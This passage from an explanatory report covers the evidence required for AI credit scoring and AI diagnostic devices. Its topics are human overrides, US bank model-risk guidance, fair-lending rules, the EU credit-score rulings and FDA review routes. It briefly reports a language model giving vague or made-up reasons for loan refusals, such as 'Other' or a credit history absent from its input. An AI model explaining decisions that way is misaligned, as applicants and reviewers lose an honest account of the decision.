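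The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths, and the Norwegian measure excluded growths under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss of skill at spotting them. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but the evidence is mixed. A hospital can check for it cheaply by having doctors do some examinations without the AI.

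### When loan officers overrule the score

A loan officer's override helps only if the officer has information the model lacks or notices a mistake, though lenders often present human review as a safeguard against a bad score. In the first section's loan example, the model refuses 150 people at a threshold of 20%, and 60 of them would default. If an officer approves 30 of the 150 at random, about 12 will default. At that threshold, the lender treats one bad loan as equal to refusing four good borrowers, so the overrides do more good than harm only if fewer than 6 of the 30 default.

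Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that used an AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back. The AI recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, and found that the officers increased profit on average.

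The officers added more when their notes covered facts not easily available to the AI, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the business was in a lawsuit. They added less when they shared a home town with the borrower, had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were working at peak hours or around holidays. The published results imply that the useful information was worth roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent, and that fatigue and distrust of the AI cost up to 1.4 points. The signs of distrust were indirect, such as officers asking for data that the AI had already processed. Because the study covers only approved loans, it can't show whether officers refused people who would have repaid.

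Experiments also suggest that human discretion can help. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 firms that sell to customers on credit, and let a randomly chosen group of them adjust a machine's risk score. According to Chen and colleagues, the firms with more discretion reduced their credit risk more. In a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. But in car lending, Chen and colleagues report, machines outperformed human underwriters, who had a motive to offer low rates to win business.

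Loan officers' pay can matter as much as their judgment. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a controlled experiment in which a bank paid officers by the volume they lent. New loans rose by 31% and the default rate by 24%, although the borrowers looked no riskier on paper. Banning overrides doesn't remove the problem. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl) examines a lender whose officers had no discretion but were also paid by volume. The officers entered applications several times until the score passed the cut-off, which a count of formal overrides would have missed. Loans with more attempts were more likely to default.

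Reviewers can also fail to stop discrimination, or add their own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In each of 12 pairs, participants chose one applicant for a loan or a job, either alone or with advice from one of two AIs. One AI ignored gender and nationality, while the other strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the second AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

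The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, so their review did not prevent the latter's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and a reviewer can override a fair recommendation to suit such a preference. The setting was artificial, because the loans were small sums in an online game. Participants also earned more by choosing applicants who performed well, which gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory AI because it was more accurate. Real loan officers have similar incentives, though. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

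### Testing the reviewer

The law sometimes requires human oversight, but a reviewer protects people only if the reviewed decisions are better than the system's own. The simplest test compares the system alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. If the reviewer is meant to prevent discrimination, the assessor should compare the gaps between groups as well as total errors.

The override rate can't settle this. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and 100 are wrong.

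| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides often | 100 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Overrides selectively | 60 | 45 | 15 | 70 |

The second reviewer looks the most vigilant and picks out errors four times better than chance, but makes the decisions worse. If all errors matter equally, review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are right.

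To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, the assessor can plant errors in stored cases, including missed and false alerts. Measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 planted errors. If 30% of the recommendations are wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, 200 cases are enough. At a more realistic 1%, the test needs 6,000 cases. The shorter test may overstate the catch rate, because reviewers may stay more alert when they see a mistake in every third case than when they see one a week.

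It also helps to record the reviewer's own decision before showing the system's, as the researchers did in Nigeria. The assessor can then count how often the advice turned a wrong decision into a right one and how often it did the reverse. But deciding first may make reviewers more independent than they would be at work, so the test should follow the order the lender or hospital will use.

The test should also include reviewers' working conditions. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, lists several assumptions about human oversight that often prove wrong, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and a practical way to override the system. The time reviewers have is easy to check. If ten people review 50,000 loan applications a month and each works 160 hours, they have less than two minutes per application. The Chinese loan officers had half an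 hour and could question the applicant, so the evidence that their review adds value is a poor guide to how well reviewers do when they see only a score and a button.

Once the system is in use, the lender should record every recommendation, final decision and reason, along with each earlier attempt to enter the application. It can then check how many of the loans that officers approved against the system's advice default. The lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, including those the system would have approved but an officer refused, unless it approves a small random sample of that group anyway.

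## What evidence must a lender produce?

Bank examiners ask whether a credit model could lose the bank money, fair-lending enforcers ask whether it discriminates, and a refused applicant can ask for the reasons. In 2026 US regulators loosened the rules on model checks and discrimination but did not change the applicant's right to reasons. Most of these rules describe a kind of evidence without setting a pass mark, so lenders with equally good models can keep very different evidence.

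### Validating a bank's model

Validation means checking whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. From April 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, a guidance letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 describe the same four activities.

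To check conceptual soundness, the validator reviews the model's design, including its data, its assumptions and the choice of what to predict. For example, the validator might ask why a model learned only from approved borrowers. A machine-learned model may have no theory to examine, so SR 26-2 lets the validator measure how the inputs affect the score, or compare the model with another model.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank's model predicts 40 defaults among 850 approved applicants, and a year later 55 have defaulted. If the model were right, 55 or more defaults would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the model is probably wrong or the economy has changed. But each bank sets its own limit on how far results may differ from predictions. Defaults here are 38% above the prediction, so a bank with a 25% limit would have to act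 and a bank with a 50% limit would not, though both would be following the guidance.

"Effective challenge" is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed, so an analyst who finds a fault but can't delay the launch doesn't qualify. Monitoring continues after launch, as customers, products and markets change.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
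|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or most fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks | No size limit in the letter | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as its risk requires |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model | Rigour counts for more than where validators sit in the organisation |

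The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with SR 26-2. But a footnote allows them to act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank with no validation file is probably safe from criticism if it has had no losses, but the missing file would look much worse after a large loss.

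The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, was labeled guidance but had more force in practice than that suggested. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that the letter was a rule. The piece predicts that examiners will keep asking questions under the new version.

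Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. SR 26-2 allows earlier use when there is an urgent business need, if the bank explains the model's limits to the people concerned and considers controls such as restricting its use. A bank that buys a model is still supposed to learn how the vendor designed it, what data the vendor used and how well the model performs. The agencies acknowledge that the vendor may keep the code and data secret, but they don't explain how to validate a model without them.

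The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls for themselves. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income and debts, and fixed rules then decide whether to approve the loan. The extraction uses generative AI, and the rules may count as a deterministic process, so the guidance might cover neither step. In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

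Even a thorough validation can miss harm to applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, a definition that excludes the losses of applicants who are wrongly refused. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which included an appendix on both legal compliance and financial soundness.

### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

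On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI. The framework has six "pillars", which might apply to a loan tool as follows.

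| Pillar | What an examiner might look for |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A record of what the tool may do, which data it may read and when a person must step in |
| Risk | A rating based on the harm a failure could do and how much authority the tool has |
| Control | Human approval or live monitoring, data checks, security and legal compliance |
| Oversight | Named people who answer for the tool and receive reports of changes and incidents |
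| Resilience | A tested way to suspend the tool and keep lending without it |
| Assurance | Tests showing that the controls still work |

The framework sensibly bases its risk rating on consequences instead of technical sophistication, because a simple scorecard that refuses mortgages can do more damage than an advanced chatbot that reports branch opening hours. It also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each output before the bank uses it, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The second arrangement is much cheaper, but it catches an individual bad refusal only if the person notices it.

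None of this binds a bank. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Almost every item describes what a bank "may" do. The published summaries mention no minimum sample or maximum flip rate, so two examiners could follow the framework and still reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

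Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework three weeks later. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main complaint, that the OCC did not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also says the OCC left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

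The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. Under the framework, examiners should not require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the oversight pillar suggests that the board may establish one. The complaint about boards is only partly fair, since the same passage describes the board and senior managers assigning responsibility and receiving reports, though only as things they "may" do. As for unexplained refusals, banks already have a legal duty to give reasons. The framework doesn't change that duty, but it includes no test of whether the reasons are true. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which would be a new requirement.

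### Discrimination claims after the 2026 rule

Regulation B sets out how lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans credit discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits. For almost 50 years it recognised disparate impact claims, which need no proof of intent, under the name "effects test".

The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act doesn't provide for the test. It is still illegal to treat applicants differently because of a protected trait, or to deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for one.

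The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the credit law. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, reasoning that a discrimination law covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset. The Fair Housing Act refers to results when it forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, while the credit law forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and has no equivalent phrase. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the bureau also says that the Supreme Court has never extended these claims to every discrimination law. The bureau accepted that people had relied on the old reading but gave more weight to matching the statute.

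The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, sets out the case against the rule in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It argues that in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case, the Supreme Court had already read similar words to cover disparate impact. Committee reports from the 1970s state that Congress wanted the *Griggs* approach to apply to credit, and Congress has amended the Act several times since without rejecting it. The bureau's argument is simpler and will probably appeal to judges who distrust committee reports, but the bureau has to explain why regulators from both parties read the Act the other way for five decades.

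The National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. Both companies help lenders test for discrimination, so they also have a commercial interest in the case. The plaintiffs in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* argue that the rule contradicts the Act and that the bureau broke the rules for making regulations. For example, it allowed only 32 days for comments and convened no small-business panel. They also dispute the acting director's authority. A judge could cancel the rule on one of the procedural grounds without deciding what the Act means.

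The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it remains in force. Judge Beryl Howell's timetable for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on lending law, the losing side is likely to appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well" agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed a second case in that state on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), so the two courts could disagree.

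Under the old regulation, a challenger could use a less discriminatory alternative to argue that the lender should switch models. Under the new one, a disparity proves nothing by itself, and the useful evidence is whatever shows why the lender chose its inputs. An outside assessor who measures a disparity still can't measure the lender's motive.

This may also discourage testing. If a lender discovers that one input closely tracks race and keeps it anyway, a claimant could present the test report as evidence of intent. A lender that never ran the test would have no such report, but it would also have nothing to show a court or regulator that still recognises disparate impact.

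### Mortgages and state law

The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act. In an earlier post, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that this Act covers any loan secured on a home, including refinancing and home equity loans, whatever the borrower spends the money on. The housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact, but that wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The rule is therefore likely to have its biggest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. If a bank used one model for mortgages and personal loans, and both had the same disparity, mortgage applicants would have a claim under federal law that the CFPB now denies to personal loan applicants.

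State law fills part of the gap. New Jersey recently adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York also have strong anti-discrimination laws, and their regulators and attorneys general may still bring cases based on effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of this in writing. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance in September 2026 on the civil rights laws they will keep enforcing, including in lending.

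Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, including lending. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, so New Jersey's regulations are a firmer basis for a claim.

A lender that operates nationally will probably keep testing everywhere, since running one model in New Jersey and another in Texas costs more than running the tests. A lender that operates only in states without such a rule has much less reason to test. Examinations have also become less likely to reveal whether a lender tests. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending exams.

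### The reasons owed to a refused applicant

A US lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific, principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. Official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. One language model gave "Other" as its reason for half its refusals in some neighbourhoods, which would plainly not be specific enough.

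The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it warned them against ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that wasn't the real reason. Circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should rely on the regulation instead. According to NCLC, the 2026 rule did not change the section on adverse action notices.

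With a scorecard, the lender can work out the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with those of other applicants. The official commentary allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. In this invented case, the pass mark is 140 and the applicant scored 90.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
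|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 42 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 18 | 17 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on debt (20), followed by length of history (15). Compared with everyone, the applicant lost the most on missed payments (25), followed by length of history (18). A notice that lists two reasons would include length of history either way, but the other reason would be debt under the first method and missed payments under the second. Both methods are legitimate, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things.

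A complex model does not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Many lenders use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a typical approved applicant has a 5% risk of default. Missed payments alone would raise the risk to 15%, high debt alone to 8%, and both together to 25%, above the lender's threshold of 20%.

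The method adds the factors one at a time, in every order, and averages the increases from each factor. Missed payments add 10 points if they come first (5% to 15%) and 17 if they come second (8% to 25%), an average of 13.5. Debt adds 3 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 6.5. The averages sum to the full 20-point increase, and missed payments are the main reason for it.

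Now suppose the model receives missed payments as two inputs, one for credit cards and one for other loans. The applicant has missed both kinds, and the model reacts to either one exactly as it would to both. The applicant and the refusal are the same as before, but the two inputs now split the points, with about 6.2 each, while debt gets 7.7. Debt becomes the first reason on the list because missed payments were divided into two inputs.

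Another common method is to remove one factor at a time and measure how far the risk falls. When the two kinds of missed payment are separate inputs, removing either one leaves the risk at 25% because the other is still there. Removing the high debt cuts it to 15%. A lender using this method would give debt as the only reason and leave out missed payments.

An assessor can check whether the reasons in the notices depend on the method used to calculate them by grouping related inputs and calculating the reasons again. If the first reason changes for many applicants, the notices depend heavily on the method. Recording the comparison group, the grouping of inputs and the software version in the evidence file would also help someone else reproduce a given notice. With a language model, the assessor should change the facts cited in the model's explanation and run the case again before accepting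 it, since a model can cite a credit history that was not in its input.

### Credit scores in the EU's highest court

European applicants get their rights to an explanation mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though the AI Act adds duties for credit scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Credit bureaus used to argue that it didn't apply to them because they only produced a score, and lenders could argue that it didn't apply to them because their staff made the decision.

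After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, told her the score and how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The bureau argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would owe her an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

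An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human review, put their case and contest the result.

The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that refuses 98 of 100 people with poor scores would clearly qualify, but lawyers could disagree about one that refuses 70. The best evidence is the lender's record of how often officers went against the score and what they knew when they did.

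*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what the company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. The court held that she was entitled to know, in clear language, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

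That suggestion is practical, but it has the same weakness as removing one factor at a time. An applicant with two kinds of missed payment would learn that correcting either alone changes nothing, which is true but quite misleading. The company would have to vary related facts together to give a fair picture.

If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer sees. An outsider can therefore still inspect a secret model, whereas SR 26-2 doesn't guarantee that a US bank can inspect a model it buys.

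US lenders must give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a model made it, but a few short phrases usually satisfy the law. Applicants in Europe have a right to a fuller explanation of the logic behind a decision, but only if the decision was automated and they ask for the explanation.

### Mandatory, expected and voluntary evidence

"Expected" in this table means that an examiner is likely to ask for the evidence, although lacking it isn't a violation in itself.

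| Evidence | Status | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Specific principal reasons for a refusal | Mandatory | US lenders |
| No different treatment by protected trait, and no deliberate stand-ins | Mandatory | US lenders |
| Justification for a disparate impact in home loans | Mandatory if someone brings a valid claim | US lenders, under the Fair Housing Act |
| The same justification for other loans | Depends on state law; the federal position is in litigation | US lenders |
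| Validation and monitoring of credit models | Expected | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Purpose, risk rating and controls for generative AI | Voluntary, though examiners may ask | Banks that the OCC supervises |
| Independent outside audit of a lending model | Voluntary under federal rules | US lenders |
| Explanation of the procedure applied to the person's data | Mandatory on request | Lenders and credit bureaus in the EU that make automated decisions |
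| Human review and a way to contest the decision | Mandatory on request where the decision rests on contract or consent | Lenders and credit bureaus in the EU that make automated decisions |

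## What evidence must the maker of a diagnostic system produce?

The maker of a diagnostic system usually can't sell it in the US until the FDA has reviewed evidence about it, whereas a US lender can start using a credit model without asking a regulator first. How much evidence the FDA requires depends on whether the software counts as a medical device and, if it does, which of three routes it takes to market.

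### When software counts as a medical device

Under US law, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't typically regulate software for scheduling or billing, even if it runs on the same language model as a diagnostic tool.

Congress has also excluded "clinical decision support" software, which helps health professionals decide what to do, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must display or analyse medical information, and its recommendations must go to professionals, not patients. It must also let those professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

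A program that looks for cancer in mammograms therefore can't use this exclusion. A program that compares a patient's symptoms with published guidelines and shows the doctor which guideline it applied probably can, but not if it gives its advice directly to patients.

The FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the reasons. Independent review is hard to apply to a machine-learned model. Suppose a tool reports a 30% risk of sepsis and lists the five inputs that raised the score most. A doctor can check that the inputs are correct, but not that together they justify 30%. Competent lawyers could disagree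 about whether this counts as independent review, and if it does, the tool never goes to the FDA.

The exclusion also assumes that professionals who can check the advice will do so. The radiologists who got suggestions from a fake AI often accepted the wrong ones, even though they had the mammogram in front of them.

### Three routes to market

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
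|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to that one |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but no similar device exists | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, given the controls the FDA sets |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials |

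More than 96% of AI devices took the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by the trade magazine 24x7. This route requires the maker to compare its device with an existing one, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate for an AI device can be a device that contains no AI.

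Standards could slip if each new device is compared only with an earlier one, its predicate. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cancers, and reviewers accept any new device that is at most 2 percentage points worse than its predicate. The fifth device after the first could find only 80%, even though each one seemed equivalent to its predicate. Reviewers can reject a device if they see this decline, but they may not notice it if each maker tests on different cases.

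The FDA can require stronger evidence under the De Novo route. In 2018 it used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye damage without a specialist interpreting them. Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company that made it, and his colleagues tested it on 900 patients at primary care clinics. It achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% they had set beforehand.

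The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, which included values below the target. An assessor who compared only the sensitivity estimate with the target would pass the device, but RISED requires the whole interval to clear the limit, so under its rule the result would be inconclusive. Later devices can use a De Novo device as their predicate, so a judgment like this can affect many products.

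### What goes into a submission

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) describes what a submission for an AI device should contain. It is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. However, reviewers can ask for any other information they need to reach a decision.

The FDA first wants to know where the data came from. The maker should name each clinical site, give the dates and number of cases, and explain the data's limits. Makers can remove incomplete records from their training data, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. Suppose a device finds 92% of cancers on clear X-rays and 60% on blurred ones, and one X-ray in ten is blurred. Its sensitivity in a hospital would be about 89%, but a maker that removed the blurred images from its test data would report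 92%.

The maker should also keep the test data away from the developers and, in general, collect it at different sites from the training data. Using different sites would expose a model that had learned to recognise a particular hospital. But the FDA warns that a false clue can appear in both the training and test data. For example, doctors may photograph suspicious moles beside a ruler, and a model that has learned to spot rulers would then pass the test at any clinic where doctors do this.

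If clinicians supplied the reference standard, the maker should report how many there were, their qualifications, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. It should also explain what it did with unclear or missing results. With these details, a reviewer could check whether dentists had graded the same X-rays as the AI, or whether the maker had dropped every disputed scan.

The FDA recommends a confidence interval for every performance figure, and separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, clinical site and equipment. If users can choose the threshold, the maker should give results for each setting. But the general recommendations set no minimum number of cases for a group and no maximum gap between groups. A maker could follow them by reporting that its device found nine of the ten cancers in Black women, with an interval from 60% to 98%, and the reviewer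 would still have to decide whether that was good enough.

The FDA treats misunderstanding as a risk in itself. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. A usability test can show whether staff would notice the mismatch and whether doctors understand what a score means. Showing that doctors make better decisions with the score requires a clinical trial.

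The label should state that the device uses AI and describe its training data, test results and known limitations. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, doctors should know this before they trust the model's diagnosis of that form. The FDA suggests a "model card", a short standard summary, but doesn't require one.

Monitoring after sale is the weakest part of the draft. Under the draft, the label should explain how users can monitor the device's performance if safe use depends on it. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that one group pointed out in its comments that the FDA encourages monitoring without requiring it, and doesn't clearly set out mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, was largely positive and urged the agency to finalise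 the guidance.

Manufacturers don't want much more monitoring. AdvaMed, their trade group, argues that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that no single approach suits every device, MedTech Dive reports. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, partly because rural hospitals lack the money and staff to monitor everything. Both have a point about cost. However, the first version of Epic's sepsis model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published its failures, so it seems unwise to assume that somebody is checking these systems.

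### Updates the FDA has approved in advance

Makers often want to retrain a model after release, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the original submission, on any of the three routes.

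Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays for radiologists. Its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new scanners and test it on 2,000 X-rays the developers have never seen. If sensitivity is at least 90% and false alarms have not increased, the company can release the new version straight to hospitals. It can't use this plan to release a version that tells patients directly whether they need a biopsy, however accurate that version is, because the plan doesn't cover the new users or the new purpose.

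A plan could also let the company adjust the threshold at each hospital within a stated range. That would help when the original threshold is too low, as it was in the NHS breast-screening study.

The plan should limit how many attempts the company gets. If a version that is slightly too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such versions will pass, even if each is tested on a fresh sample. Reusing one test set causes a different problem, because the developers learn which changes improve the score on those images. A reviewer who sees only the result of the successful test can't detect either problem.

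### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

A change control plan works best when the maker can list the changes it expects and the inputs the device will receive. Both are difficult with generative AI. If a chatbot asks a patient five questions, and each answer could take ten meaningfully different forms, there are 100,000 possible conversations about one complaint. Another company may also update the underlying language model at any time.

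On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

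The FDA suggests judging a device's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. Software that produces a score for future heart disease is at the first level, and software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department is at the second.

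Lenz compares the two axes with the standard method in device safety, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right. Software that acts alone gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake, but neither axis measures how often it makes one. That omission is reasonable if the FDA uses the axes to decide how much testing a device needs, but it would make them a misleading measure of whether the device is safe.

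According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering conversational tools that start with general information and become more directive as the exchange continues. A tool that sends people for urgent care can do harm by missing emergencies or by filling emergency departments with people who don't need to be there.

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first stage is benchmarking, in which the device takes standard tests of medical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance in new settings. The second is clinical confirmation. Depending on the risk, this could mean running the device on past patients' data, having it talk to actors playing patients, asking clinicians to judge its answers, or carrying out a prospective study or a "shadow deployment" (a silent trial).

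The second stage is necessary because a good benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well a device works in real use. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 did much better alone than the doctors who used it. A silent trial wouldn't reveal that gap either, since nobody sees the device's advice. A mental health device could pass or fail depending on which clinicians the maker hires to judge its answers, if they disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did.

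The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarking or regular reviews of a sample of outputs. Whether this is a good trade depends on how quickly monitoring would find a fault. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000. If clinicians review 200 conversations a month, they have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in any given month. The chance rises to 55% after four months, but by then about 400 patients have received dangerous advice. Reviewing samples is therefore much better suited to common, minor faults than to rare, serious ones.

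Lenz doubts that the FDA would make the trade, because it has offered something similar in earlier guidance and been reluctant to follow through. Lenz's more basic objection is that a maker normally derives its pass marks from the device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for software whose outputs vary.

The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary "master file" for devices built on another company's language model. The model's developer would send confidential information to the agency. Device makers could refer to it in their submissions but would still have to test the finished device. The file would help with unannounced model updates only if the developer kept it current. Covington notes that the FDA is also asking which contracts and technical controls would help device makers detect such updates.

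### Where the commenters disagree

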